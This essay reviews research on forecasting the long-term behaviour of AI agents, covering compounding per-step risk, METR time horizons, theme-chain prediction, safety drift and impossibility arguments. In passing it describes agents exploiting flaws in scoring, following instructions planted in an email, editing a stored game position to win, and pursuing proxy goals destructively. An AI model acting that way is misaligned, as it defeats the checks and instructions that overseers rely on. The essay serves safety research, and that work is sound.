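# The case for predicting an advanced AI model's longer-term behaviour before and during deployment

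## What longer-term behaviour is and what predicting it could mean

The longer-term behaviour of an AI model is what the model does over many steps of work, rather than the next word it writes or the next button it presses. This began to matter in practice when companies started giving models whole tasks to complete on their own, such as repairing a piece of software or booking a trip. Since at least 2023, some AI safety researchers have argued that people cannot safely deploy very advanced AI unless they can anticipate what such work will lead to. Other researchers doubt that anyone could forecast the steps of a highly capable system, or think that safety should rest on something other than forecasts.

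Much of the argument concerns systems more capable than today's, and it uses two terms for them. Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people, though definitions vary. The Star's *How do you measure an AI boom?* (2026) sets the bar at "most of what a skilled human can do", while The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* sets it higher, at outperforming humans on most tasks. Transformative AI is AI that changes society on the scale of the industrial revolution. This term concerns effects rather than breadth of ability, so a system that only did scientific research could be transformative without being general.

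### From tokens to trajectories

A language model produces text one token at a time, where a token is a word or a piece of a word. The model takes in all the text so far and computes many internal numbers, called activations, which it uses to calculate a probability for every token in its vocabulary. After "the train leaves at", the token "noon" might get 8% and "six" 5%. The software around the model picks one token at random, weighted by these probabilities, and adds it to the text. The model then repeats the process on the longer text. The probability of a whole passage is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each calculated given all the text before it.

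Anyone who can run the model can read off the probabilities for the next token, so in one sense that token needs no forecasting. Longer outputs are harder to predict. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10^50 possible continuations of just ten tokens, and nobody can list them all and add up the probabilities of those that are, say, rude. A developer can remove the randomness by always taking the most likely token, but still has to run the model to the end to find out what it writes. The usual approach is to generate a number of continuations and look at them.

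An agent is a model that acts in a loop, choosing an action, seeing the result and choosing again. The model itself only produces text, and software turns that text into action. *The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of research on agents that work through long tasks, calls this software the harness. At each turn, the harness gives the model the task and a record of what has happened so far. The model writes a request, for instance to open a web page or run a program. The harness carries out the request and adds the result to the record. The loop continues until the model declares the task finished or the harness stops it at a limit on time or length.

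A trajectory is the whole sequence of actions and results from the start of a task to its end. Its probability is again a product, but now of two kinds of factor: the chance that the model chooses each action given the record so far, and the chance that the world returns each result given that action. Only the first kind comes from the neural network. Whether a website is down or a colleague replies with new instructions depends on the world, and such results affect every later action. Even with a perfect understanding of the model, part of the trajectory would therefore remain uncertain.

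The horizon is how far ahead a task or forecast reaches. Chen and colleagues measure a task's horizon by the number of sequential decisions or actions it takes, and they treat it as a property of the task, whichever system attempts it. They distinguish it from context length, the amount of text a model can take in at once, because a harness can summarise earlier work to fit a long task into a short context. The other common measure is the time a skilled person would need for the task.

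### Four objects of prediction

Suppose the office manager of a small charity asks an agent to book a two-night trip for twelve staff on a budget of £3,000. The agent has a browser, the staff calendar and the charity's payment card. It has found dates that suit everyone and is looking at a hotel that would cost £3,200. The question "What will the agent do?" can mean at least four things.

A developer could predict the agent's next action, which may be to click "reserve", go back to the search page or write to the manager. This is the easiest forecast to make and check, because the developer can stop the agent at this point, have the model choose a hundred times, and count how often it picks each action. It is also the least informative. Clicking "reserve" is harmless if the hotel allows free cancellation and the agent means to ask the manager afterwards, and going back to the search page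 may lead to a long search that ends with the agent booking an unsuitable hostel.

The course of this one trajectory is broader than any single action, and includes whether the agent will end up over budget and whether it will ask before it pays. Good forecasts of single actions do not guarantee a good forecast of the whole course. If a forecaster is right about each next action 95% of the time, and the errors are independent, the chance of getting a sequence of fifty actions entirely right is 0.95^50, or about 8%. But the manager only needs to know whether the agent will overspend, which may be predictable even when the exact sequence is not.

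A developer who sells the agent to thousands of offices wants to know how often it overspends without asking across many trajectories. If the rate is one in 10,000, the charity still doesn't know whether the agent will overspend on its own booking. Measuring a rate this low is difficult because a tester needs about 30,000 trajectories to have a 95% chance of seeing even one case. The trajectories must also resemble those that occur in use, or the tester will have measured the rate for a different population.

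Predicting longer-term behaviour could also mean predicting its consequences in the world. The £200 may be trivial, or it may have been set aside for something more important. If thousands of agents prefer the same hotels, prices may rise for everybody, even though no single trajectory contains anything that looks like a mistake. Forecasting these consequences requires knowledge of charities and hotel markets as well as of models, which even a perfect record of the agent's actions would not supply.

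A claim that someone can or cannot predict an AI system's behaviour is therefore incomplete unless it specifies which of these objects is being predicted. A developer may know precisely how often an agent overspends without knowing which booking will go wrong. A monitor that tracks one agent closely may predict problems in that trajectory but be of no use for deciding, months earlier, whether to release the model.

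### The arithmetic of repetition

Small risks at each step can become large ones over a trajectory. Let p be the chance of a harmful act at any one step, and suppose that the steps are independent of one another. The chance of getting through one step without harm is 1 − p, and through n steps (1 − p)^n. The chance of at least one harmful act is then

1 − (1 − p)^n.

If each step independently has a 0.1% chance of being harmful, the chance of at least one harmful step is about 9.5% over 100 steps, 63% over 1,000 and more than 99% over 5,000. Keeping that chance below 1% over 1,000 steps would require a per-step chance of about one in 100,000. So a model whose steps are harmless 999 times in 1,000 when tested singly can still cause harm in most long trajectories.

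The 63% figure assumes that the steps are independent. Suppose instead that nine in ten trajectories carry no risk, while in the tenth the agent misreads its instructions at the outset and each step has a 1% chance of harm. The average over all steps is still 0.1%, but harm occurs in almost every trajectory of the bad kind and in none of the others, so the chance of harm over 1,000 steps is about 10%. If we don't know how the steps depend on one another, an average of 0.1% per step is consistent with any chance of harm over 1,000 steps from 0.1% (all the harm falls in one trajectory in a thousand) to 100% (every trajectory contains exactly one harmful act).

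The chance per step may also change during a task. Chen and colleagues describe agents that lose track of earlier decisions or drift from the goal as a task goes on, in which case a rate measured over the first fifty steps would be too low for the nine-hundredth. If an agent notices and repairs its own errors, that would push the later rate down. The formula also counts harmful acts regardless of their size, so a duplicate email and an emptied bank account each add one. It is best read as a warning about scale, and an actual estimate would need evidence on how p behaves over long trajectories.

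### How long agents can now work

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, introduced the most widely used measure of length in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). The measure is a model's 50% time horizon, which is the time human experts typically take to complete tasks at which the model has a 50% chance of success. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a METR page with running updates, describes the procedure. METR pays skilled professionals to do the tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and averages the times of those who succeed. It runs each agent six times on every task, then fits a curve on which the chance of success falls as the human time rises. The chance of success is 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b), where t is the human time, h is the horizon and b is the steepness of the curve, so it equals one half when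 t = h.

By this measure, growth has been fast. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) gives rounded figures of 30 seconds for GPT-3.5, the model behind the original ChatGPT, 4 minutes for GPT-4 in March 2023, 3 hours for GPT-5 in August 2025 and 12 hours for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. The last estimate had a confidence interval of 5 to 66 hours. METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, another Anthropic model, to its page on 8 May 2026, with an estimate of at least 16 hours and a notice that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its task suite.

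The suite had run short of hard tasks. METR (2026) enlarged it to 228 tasks in January, 31 of which would take a person eight hours or more. METR had measured human times for only five of those 31, and the other 26 times were estimates.

METR published a further update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), on 20 November 2026, with longer and more open-ended tasks. It adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), drawing on a report in The Information, states that recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length doubles roughly every 3.6 months. That figure is second-hand, and the human times in METR's new suite are again mostly estimates.

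Two outside checks suggest that the upward trend in time horizons looks solid but any single horizon is a rough figure. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) carried the uncertainty in the human times through the whole calculation. The doubling time moved by less than 10% in every variation, but a systematic error in the human times as large as the spread between people would shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) found that going from 3 minutes of human time to 30 is much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

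A horizon of 16 hours describes the difficulty of the task, not how long the agent runs. METR notes that agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. Running time can also be much longer than the horizon. Rodriguez's *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* recounts that Anthropic said in late 2025 that Claude could work alone for more than 30 hours on a messaging application, while METR put the horizon of Claude Opus 4.5, a model of the same period, at 320 minutes. The 50% success rate is an average across tasks, and the chance of success on a particular task can be very different. On tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours, close to its horizon as METR then estimated it, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and was inconsistent on the rest. Knowing which task an agent is doing may therefore be more useful for forecasting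 a particular trajectory than knowing the average.

The tasks are also tidier than most work, with clear instructions and results that a program can check. Models did less well on judgment in the November update. METR had them design new AI evaluations, and the staff who scored these found none useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). OpenAI's *Research acceleration* estimates that agents inside the company completed 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks in October 2026, up from 23% in March, and 35% of four-to-eight-hour tasks. A success rate below one half on two-to-four-hour tasks suggests a horizon far shorter than a working week, although METR and OpenAI judge success differently. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, concludes from such company data that horizons in real work are far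 shorter than the benchmark implies and that the gap is widening.

A time horizon does not give a value for n in the arithmetic of repetition. Agents often need fewer actions than people do, so a week of human work may take an agent many steps or relatively few. The measure also records only whether the agent finished. METR's reviewers look for runs where an agent exploited a flaw in the scoring, and correct the result. But if the charity's booking were a task in the suite, and the scoring program checked only for twelve confirmed beds, an agent that spent £3,200 without asking would pass.

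## The argument that safe deployment requires prediction

In late 2023 Nicky Pochinkov, a mostly independent AI safety researcher, wrote that being able to predict the longer-term behaviour of AGI or transformative AI was "paramount" if such systems were to operate safely in society. He was recruiting for a project at AI Safety Camp, a programme in which small teams work on AI safety problems. Much research on the inside of language models looked at the probabilities for the next token, but he wanted to forecast the broad course of the text after it, and eventually what an agent would do.

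Pochinkov saw three uses for these forecasts. First, a developer could learn more about a model before releasing it, because a summary of the courses the model is likely to take covers more than a few sampled outputs, which take time to generate and read. Second, an operator could notice when a model's plans change. If the forecast for the charity's booking agent suddenly changed from "compare hotels, then ask the manager" to "compare hotels, then pay", the operator would have a reason to look, even though the agent had not yet done anything wrong. Third, because the forecast comes before the actions, the operator could prevent the agent from carrying out the new plan.

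He doubted that a first version of the project would do much to reduce existential risk, but he saw a clearer benefit for research. When scientists delete part of a network to test whether they have understood it, forecasts of its outputs before and after the deletion would show what else they had changed.

### The robot that walks north

Pochinkov worried that a model might move toward an outcome that it doesn't represent anywhere. His example is a robot that encodes only the goal "go north 1 mile every day". Starting from London, it would reach the North Pole, about 2,660 miles away, in a little over seven years if it could cross the sea. Someone looking for its destination would find only a direction and a distance in its program, and would see only a one-mile walk if they watched it for a day.

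Anyone with the rule and a globe can work out the robot's destination in advance, so Pochinkov went too far in concluding that one could infer it only by studying the robot over longer periods. The destination depends on the planet as well as the robot. On an endless flat plain, the same robot would be heading nowhere in particular. Even a complete reading of the robot's internals would therefore not reveal the destination, because someone would also have to work out where the rule leads in the world where the robot will act.

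Past behaviour is not enough either. Pochinkov's later post *Axes of planning in LLMs partial lit review* describes two robots. Both walk a mile north each day, but only one does it to reach the Pole. Their records are identical as long as the ground is clear. If a crevasse blocks the way, the robot that wants to reach the Pole may walk south for a week to get round it, while the other will stop at the edge or fall in.

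Language models are much more complicated than these robots. Nobody can write down the daily rule of a large neural network, and what the network does next depends on everything in the record so far. The example shows that a system can move towards an outcome without representing it, but not how often this happens in real models.

### Predicting chains of themes

To forecast a text without writing it, Pochinkov proposed predicting themes instead of tokens. A theme is a short label for a stretch of text, such as "recipe ingredients". Researchers would give a language model many prompts and have it generate several texts for each, perhaps ten to begin with. Another language model would reduce each text to a chain of themes. The researchers would also save the first model's activations at the end of each prompt, before it wrote anything, and train a small predictor to predict the theme chains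 from these activations. Pochinkov suggested starting with a linear regression that predicts only the next theme, then moving on to a small neural network that predicts several themes in a row.

In his illustration, the prompt is the title of a recipe and some of its ingredients. The predictor gives 99% to "recipe ingredients" as the next theme and less than 1% to each of many others. If the model does write more ingredients, the predictor then gives 75% to "recipe instructions", 15% to "prose/story" and 8% to "rating/review". The probability of ingredients followed by instructions is therefore 0.99 × 0.75, or about 74%, and that of ingredients followed by a story is about 15%. These percentages come from a mock-up, not an experiment, but they show why the idea is attractive. Two short labels replace a huge number of possible token sequences, and nobody has to run the model beyond the prompt.

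How useful the predictions are depends a lot on the choice of themes. For an agent, the themes would be kinds of action, and the chain "search, compare, book" is useless to the charity if "book" covers both asking the manager first and paying without asking. Pochinkov thought it possible, though not likely, that the summaries would be too coarse to help. He also warned that the predictor might fail on prompts unlike those in its training data. Ten texts per prompt would almost never include a course that the model takes once in 10,000 times. *Modelling trajectories interim results* reports that the camp team could tell from activations what type of text the model was processing, but that its attempts to predict later text from them were disappointing.

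### Acceptable steps with an unacceptable sum

Suppose a school lets an AI agent manage its computer storage. The agent may delete any file of which another copy exists, and it may set the backup system to keep deleted files for anything from thirty days to seven years. On Monday the main server is nearly full, so the agent deletes the records of pupils who left more than ten years ago, after checking that the backup holds them all. On Thursday the bursar asks it to reduce the backup bill, and the agent cuts the retention period from seven years to thirty days. Both actions follow the rules and do what a member of staff wanted, but about a month later the backup system erases the only remaining copies of the records.

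*SafetyDrift* (2026) formally defines such cases. Safety drift occurs when every action in a sequence is safe in its immediate context, but the sequence as a whole breaks a safety rule. For instance, it may be safe for an agent to read an internal document that contains passwords, or to send an email, but an agent that does one after the other can leak the passwords. Serious harm can also occur without an attacker. *HINTBench* (2026), a benchmark for auditing the work of agents, covers only failures that arise when the instructions are harmless and the tools work properly. These failures include erroneous payments and destructive operations.

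The case for prediction is strongest where the harm comes after the agent's last contribution to it. A sceptic could object that a monitor needs only memory, and for the leak this is right, because a monitor with a record of the passwords has all the information it needs to stop the email. But on Thursday the school still has all its records. A monitor with a record of Monday's deletions will not flag the new retention period unless it works out what the backup system will do over the next month.

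*PASTABench* (2026), another benchmark, is based on a similar view, that risk builds up over an agent's steps and that a verdict on the whole run comes too late for anyone to intervene. *JANUS* (2026) goes further and says that long tasks require predictive guards, which forecast where an agent's work is heading.

### Irreversible harm and greater capability

Most software improves through failure. A company releases a program, users run into a bug, and engineers fix it without anyone having had to predict it. This works if the users, and whatever they care about, survive the bug. A school that loses its records can change its rules to make next year's records safer, but it will not get the old ones back. In an extreme case, a failure could kill or disable the people who should have learned from it.

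Suppose a developer fixes faults only after they cause damage, and one failure in a hundred is irreversible. If failures are independent, the chance that at least one of the first fifty is irreversible is 1 − 0.99^50, or about 39%. For reversible failures, the case for prediction depends on cost, and it may well be cheaper to refund a charity £200 for an occasional booking error than to forecast every booking. The claim that safety requires prediction is therefore much more plausible for systems that can do irreversible harm than for agents in general.

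More capable systems are more likely to be in that position, if only because people will give them more important work. They also take on longer tasks and work faster, so a supervisor who checks their work once an hour sees a smaller share of it.

A less obvious reason is that greater capability magnifies small errors about an agent's goal. *Unpredictability and the Increasing Difficulty of AI Alignment for Increasingly Intelligent AI* develops this point. Suppose people want an objective O, but training has given the agent a proxy, O′, that omits something they care about. At the school, O might be a low storage bill with nothing valuable lost, and O′ just a low bill. A weak agent pursuing O′ compresses some old videos, which serves both objectives. A stronger one keeps finding savings after the harmless ones run out, and these further savings sacrifice whatever O′ omits. The essay cites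 a mathematical result by Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell that, under plausible assumptions, optimizing such a proxy far enough makes the true objective worse without limit. A forecast of the agent's goal that was accurate enough when the agent was weak may therefore become dangerous to rely on as it grows stronger.

The essay also argues that more capable agents are harder to predict. An agent uses its model of its surroundings to choose its actions, so a forecaster has to capture that model to know what the agent will do, and a more capable agent has a better model. If this is right, the systems that people most need to predict are also the hardest to predict.

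### Premises and assumptions

Pochinkov never set the argument out step by step. A full version needs five premises:

1. An advanced agent can cause serious harm through a course of action whose steps each look acceptable.
2. Some of this harm is irreversible, so people have to prevent it and cannot rely on learning from it.
3. To prevent it, people must anticipate where the agent's work is leading while they can still change the outcome.
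4. Forecasters can anticipate this early enough and reliably enough in the cases that matter.
5. When a forecast gives warning, people, or the safeguards they have set up, will act on it in time.

Conclusion: safe deployment of advanced AI requires prediction of its longer-term behaviour, and forecasts can meet that requirement.

Premises 1 to 3 support the first half of the conclusion, that safety requires prediction. Premises 4 and 5 support the second half, that people can make the necessary predictions. Anyone who accepts premises 1 to 3 but rejects premise 4 ought to conclude that nobody can deploy such systems safely. The premises depend on five assumptions about agents and the people who oversee them.

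| Assumption | Premise that fails if it is false | What would follow |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Serious harm can lie in sequences, and not only in single acts | Premise 1 | Checking each action on its own would be enough |
| 2. Long trajectories are regular enough to forecast | Premise 4 | Forecasts would become worthless beyond some number of steps |
| 3. Something available early carries the information | Premise 4 | Warnings would come only once the harm was under way |
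| 4. Forecasts cover rare, severe cases, and tests resemble real use | Premise 4 | Developers would know how an agent usually behaves, but not whether it is safe |
| 5. Someone can recognise a forecast of harm and act in time | Premise 5 | Forecasts could be accurate and still prevent nothing |

Premise 3 is open to a different objection. The school could bar the agent from deleting anything or changing the backup settings, and would then have little need to predict whether it would do either. Defenders of the premise must reply that these limits make the agent less useful, or that a sufficiently capable agent would find a way to do damage within them.

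There is modest experimental support for the idea that early information exists. In *Forecasting Future Behavior as a Learning Task*, Levy, Goldberg and Cooper Stickland (2026) start from the premise that relying on an AI system requires anticipating how it will behave on new inputs. They studied reasoning models, which write out many intermediate steps before they answer. For each question they ran the model ten times and counted how often it gave the same answer. They then trained a copy of the model to estimate this consistency from a single run. On questions of mathematics, fact-checking and logic, the trained forecaster did better than GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, two much larger models that read the same run as ordinary text. So a run can contain information about later runs that models reading it as text can miss. But the forecaster needs a finished run, and it predicts what the model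 would do on another attempt, not how the current one will end. The models in these experiments were also small, and they answered questions rather than acting in the world.

Assumption 4 is harder to satisfy because there are few examples of irreversible harm to learn from, and a good developer wants to avoid causing any. Long deployments add to the difficulty. *Emergence World* (2026), a platform for studying groups of agents over weeks or months, starts from the view that nobody can confidently apply the results of short, isolated tests to deployed agents until someone has measured how the two differ.

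The rarity of serious harm also makes warnings harder to act on. Suppose one trajectory in 10,000 ends in serious harm, and a forecaster flags 99% of the harmful trajectories and only 1% of the harmless ones. Out of 10,000 trajectories, it will flag about 100 harmless ones and, on average, one harmful one. A person who has investigated the first fifty warnings and found nothing may not look carefully at the next. An automatic block would avoid this problem, but it would stop about 100 harmless trajectories for every harmful one.

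### Other versions of the case

*Predictable Artificial Intelligence* (2023) treats predictability as a precondition of trust, control, alignment and safety, and ranks it above performance. Unlike Pochinkov's proposal, it calls for forecasts of outcomes, such as whether an answer will be correct or a journey safe. It regards full forecasts of behaviour as often impractical and sometimes undesirable, since people use AI partly to get outputs they could not have produced. It gives the example of six self-driving systems, all with an average performance score of 62.5%. One does badly on winding roads, so passengers can tell beforehand which journeys to avoid. Another fails in no pattern that a simple predictor can find, so passengers don't know under what conditions they can use it safely.

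The paper also defines unpredictability mathematically. Let F be the set of predictors that someone can build on a given budget, and let S be a penalty for the distance between a forecast and the outcome. The unpredictability of a system at a given horizon is the lowest average S that any predictor in F achieves. A larger budget can lower this number, but not always to zero. If an outcome is truly random and occurs 70% of the time, the best forecast is always 70%, and its average squared error is 0.7 × 0.3² + 0.3 × 0.7² = 0.21. Predictability alone does not make a system safe, since a system that fails every time has an unpredictability of zero. The paper recommends that developers trade off predictability against how well the system works.

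In *Continual Learning Requires Evaluating Trajectories*, Pacchiardi, Paskov and colleagues argue for predicting the behaviour of systems that keep learning after release, whether by remembering a conversation, writing to an external memory or changing their own weights. They want to forecast how a system's abilities and tendencies will drift as it gains experience, early enough for someone to intervene. They propose letting such systems learn in a sandbox over many sessions, pausing the learning at intervals to test them, and training monitors on the results.

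Pacchiardi and colleagues also acknowledge how their approach could fail. Their monitors rely on small differences in a system's state or experience leading to small differences in what it becomes. In a chaotic system, small differences grow exponentially. If they double every ten steps, they are about a thousand times larger after a hundred, and measuring the starting state twice as precisely extends the forecast by only ten steps. A learning system may also have several stable patterns of behaviour, and sandbox runs that lead to the benign ones provide no evidence about the others. No number of good sandbox runs can prove that both problems are absent, although a single counterexample can prove that either exists. Nobody knows how often real systems behave like this, so Pacchiardi and colleagues recommend studying today's systems to find out and designing future ones to be easier to forecast.

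*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024) calls for predicting the world more than the AI model. A system counts as guaranteed safe if it comes with a quantitative guarantee that it meets a safety specification, which is a precise statement of what must or must not happen. The guarantee depends on a world model, which predicts how an environment will change after an action and should cover all future effects that matter for the specification. At the school, the world model would have to include the fact that the backup system erases deleted files after thirty days, which nobody could learn from the agent's activations. This requirement is much harder to meet than Pochinkov's, since someone has to model everything relevant that the agent might affect.

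Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum make the strongest version of this claim. They hold that predicting AI systems is a more fundamental problem than aligning them with human values, because nobody can know that a system is aligned without knowing what it will work towards. The prediction they have in mind is whether the outcomes of running the system fall within a target set, which could be as modest as "humanity survives". It doesn't have to cover every step. They also think that people can't avoid the problem by relying on knowledge of a system's goals, because finding out what those goals are already requires predicting what the system will do. For example, a robot that seems to have learned to find a red square in a labyrinth may have learned to like red floors instead, and may start painting the ground once it has access to paint.

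They also suspect that the problem has no solution. They argue that no intelligent system can know the result of its own deliberation with certainty before it has deliberated. If a simple procedure could predict whether the system's choices will be safe, the system could run the procedure on itself and know the result in advance, so no such procedure can exist. This argument is against certainty, so it is compatible with a forecast that gives a 98% probability to a safe outcome. It is also compatible with a forecast by an outside observer with far more computing power than the system. Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum accept that such an observer could succeed in principle, but they hold that a usable safety forecast must come from a procedure simpler than the system. They write that if their argument is correct, research likely to lead to AGI would be "intrinsically unsafe". A lack of certainty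 is not enough to show this, because premise 4 fails only if no practical procedure can forecast reliably enough.

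## The view that ends can be predicted where steps cannot

People often know where someone will end up without knowing how they will get there. In 2008 Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, used this idea to explain how to reason about agents more intelligent than oneself. In one of his examples, a friend drives him to the airport in a city he doesn't know. He can't predict which way the car will turn at any junction, but he is confident that it will reach the airport. He only needs to know that his friend wants him to catch the flight, can plan a route and knows the city. He doesn't need to know where they are starting from.

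### Predicting the winner but not the moves

Someone who could predict every move of a better chess player could play just as well by making the moves they predicted. A weak player therefore can't predict all of a strong player's moves, but can predict that the strong player will win. *Vingean uncertainty*, an article in the online AI alignment encyclopaedia Arbital, describes how we grow less confident about an agent's exact actions but more confident about their outcome as the agent becomes more capable. The name comes from the novelist Vernor Vinge, who found he could not write a story about a superhumanly intelligent character.

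Chess ratings can be used to predict a player's average score against an opponent without predicting any moves. The Elo system calculates each player's rating from past results alone. A player rated 400 points above an opponent should on average score 1 / (1 + 10^(−400/400)) of the points, or about 91%.

Arbital uses a thought experiment to show how this differs from randomness. Before each move by Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, you assign a probability to every legal move. RandomBlue is an imaginary program that picks its moves at random with those probabilities. At every turn you have the same expectations about both programs' next move, yet you expect to lose to Deep Blue and to beat RandomBlue.

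Suppose you give a queen sacrifice a 10% chance in each of a hundred positions, and your figures are accurate on average. Deep Blue will sacrifice its queen in about ten of these positions, mostly where the sacrifice works. RandomBlue will also do so in about ten, but in positions picked at random, so it will usually just lose its queen. Multiplying your move probabilities together would describe RandomBlue's games correctly but Deep Blue's badly, because the probabilities leave out the fact that Deep Blue chooses the move it calculates to be best.

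An unexpected move is therefore bad news for the opponent if it comes from Deep Blue and good news if it comes from RandomBlue. Anyone who supervises a more capable agent has a similar problem, because they can't tell from a strange step alone whether it is a blunder or a good idea they have missed.

If people can predict a superior agent's ends but not its steps, safety depends more on knowing the agent's goals and abilities than on knowing its steps. Deep Blue's programmers could not foresee its moves once it played better than they did, but they knew it would try to win because they had written the criterion by which it chose moves. Where nobody has written the goal down, Arbital suggests inferring it from results. If a short description fits the outcomes of an agent's past actions, it may also describe the agent's goal, and one can expect similar outcomes in future.

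A commenter in *seq rerun belief in intelligence*, an online discussion of the airport example, objected that predictable outcomes don't require a goal. Nobody can predict one toss of a fair coin, yet about half of many tosses will land heads. That is true, but the two forecasts fail under different conditions. The driver will take another road if someone closes one, whereas later tosses won't bring the share of heads back to a half if someone bends the coin. A forecast based on a goal can therefore hold in circumstances nobody has tested, which makes it attractive for advanced AI.

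### The intentional stance

The philosopher Daniel Dennett began describing a related method in the 1970s. He distinguished three ways to predict what an object will do. From the physical stance, one applies the laws of physics to its parts. From the design stance, one assumes that it will work as designed, as people do when they set an alarm clock without knowing its mechanism. From the intentional stance, one treats it as a rational agent, works out what it ought to believe given its situation and what it ought to want given its purpose, and predicts that it will act on those beliefs to get what it wants. One of Dennett's examples was a chess computer, whose opponent can't trace the program but can expect it to make sensible moves.

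Dennett used beliefs and desires mainly to predict actions, which works best where one reasonable action stands out. If a chess program can save its queen in only one way, it will probably do that. Yudkowsky was more interested in situations where the predictor can't tell which action is best and can predict only the outcome. Dennett recognised such situations too. Someone using the intentional stance can't predict the exact words of a politician's next speech, but can guess confidently whom the politician will not attack.

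Dennett holds that an object really has beliefs and desires if attributing them to it predicts its behaviour reliably and in enough detail, whatever its internal structure. People can therefore take this approach, which he calls the intentional stance, towards a neural network that nobody knows how to interpret. But the predictions are only as good as the attributed desires, and several sets of desires may fit the same record of behaviour.

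### What a known goal leaves open

Deep Blue applied the same criterion on move 60 as on move 1. A chess app trained to keep users subscribed might instead beat strong players, who enjoy a challenge, and sometimes let beginners win. Someone who had watched it play only strong players would conclude that its goal was to win, and would wrongly expect it to always try to beat beginners.

The goals of a language-model agent can also shift during a task, because they depend partly on the text in its context. For example, the agent may read an email halfway through and follow instructions in it. Some evidence suggests that agents' failures on long tasks are inconsistent from one attempt to the next. If so, there may be no single goal that would have predicted them.

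Knowing an agent's goal may not reveal whether it will use harmful means, even if that goal is stable. This problem is easy to miss in chess because the rules limit the means. Yudkowsky (2015) points out in *Cognitive uncontainability* that a novice can't imagine everything a chess program might do on the board, but knows that it won't reach out and upset the board. Suppose instead that an agent told to win at chess has access to the computer that stores the game. It could win by outplaying its opponent or by editing the stored position, and the forecast "it will win" would be correct in both cases.

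*Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2021) cites a grimmer example, which Norbert Wiener, the founder of cybernetics, took from a story by W. W. Jacobs. A man wishes for £200 on a magical monkey's paw. He receives the money as compensation from his son's employer after the son is killed by the factory's machinery. Anyone who knew that the paw granted wishes could have predicted the £200, but that prediction would not have helped them decide whether to make the wish.

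Yampolskiy (2019) says in *Unpredictability of AI* that infinitely many paths lead to every desirable state of the world, and that the great majority of them are unsafe. He doesn't derive this claim, and it doesn't imply that an agent will probably take an unsafe path, since agents don't pick their paths at random.

A defender of Yudkowsky's view can reply that an agent's goals include preferences about means. The friend who drives to the airport also wants to avoid killing a cyclist, so the passenger doesn't need to check each turn. I think this reply succeeds, but it makes the view much more demanding.

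One sentence is enough to say that the driver wants to reach the airport, but describing how the driver weighs missing the flight against running a red light, denting the car or injuring a stranger requires a much fuller account of what the driver cares about. Nobody has such an account for a large neural network.

### Limits from the theory of computation

Some researchers make the stronger claim that computation limits what anyone can predict. The halting problem is the problem of determining whether a given program, with a given input, will stop or run for ever. Running the program may not settle this, because a program that is still going after a year might stop tomorrow. Alan Turing proved in the 1930s that no procedure gives the right answer for every program and input. If such a procedure, H, existed, someone could write a program C that runs H on C itself. C would then run for ever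 if H outputs "stops", and stop if H outputs "runs for ever". H would be wrong about C either way, so H cannot exist.

In 1953 Henry Gordon Rice extended this result to every non-trivial property of what programs compute, meaning one that some programs have and others lack. For example, no procedure can tell for every program whether it will ever print a particular word. Rice's theorem doesn't cover properties of how a program is written, such as its length, which are often easy to check.

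Alfonseca and colleagues apply the same reasoning to harm. They suppose that a procedure called Harm can always tell whether a program will harm people. For any program T and input I, they then construct a program, HaltHarm, that first runs T on I in isolation and, if T stops, harms people. HaltHarm harms people if and only if T stops, so applying Harm to it would solve the halting problem for every T and I. That is impossible, so Harm cannot exist, and neither can a strategy that allows a program to run exactly when it is harmless. To connect this with superintelligence, they assume that a superintelligent machine must be able to simulate any program on any input.

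Yampolskiy's own proof is by contradiction and needs no theory of computation. If a person could accurately predict a superintelligence's decisions, that person could make the same decisions and would be just as intelligent. But a superintelligence is by definition more intelligent than any person, so no person can accurately predict its decisions.

This is the chess argument in general form. At most, it rules out a person foreseeing every decision by thought alone, which still leaves room to predict some of the decisions or to run a copy of the system and see what it decides. Yampolskiy accepts that statistical forecasts can beat chance, and that people can typically predict a system's overall behaviour without knowing the intermediate steps. He concludes that unpredictability makes 100% safe AI impossible, but that people can still make AI safer.

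### Replies to the impossibility arguments

The theorems concern procedures that must work for every possible program, whereas a developer wants to know about one. *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021), from the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in Cambridge, compares this to mathematics, where no procedure can prove or refute every statement, but Pythagoras' theorem still has a proof. Engineers routinely predict what particular programs will do, and they can write programs in ways that make this easier.

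The response also rejects the assumption that a superintelligence would run arbitrary programs. A person with pencil and paper can also carry out any program, but people choose what to calculate, and they choose for reasons. Many agents today can write and run their own code, so a ban on arbitrary programs would make them somewhat less useful. Forecasting their behaviour requires predicting which programs they will choose to run, and this again depends on their goals. CSER accepts that complex systems may remain hard to predict in practice.

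Research on very small programs shows both the strength and the limits of this reply. A Turing machine is a minimal model of a computer that reads and writes symbols on a tape, following a table of rules with a fixed number of states. Alfonseca and colleagues noted that nobody had proved whether about 40 five-state machines run for ever. *Determination of the fifth Busy Beaver value* (Blanchard, Briggs and colleagues, 2025) settled whether each of 181,385,789 five-state machines stops, and those results cover all the others. General methods worked for all but 13 machines, which each needed a separate proof. One of the 13 starts repeating itself only after more than 10^51 steps.

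The halting problem is undecidable in general, but the team decided it for every one of these machines. That took about two years of collaboration, and a five-state machine is tiny compared with a neural network. There are six-state machines whose behaviour nobody has been able to settle.

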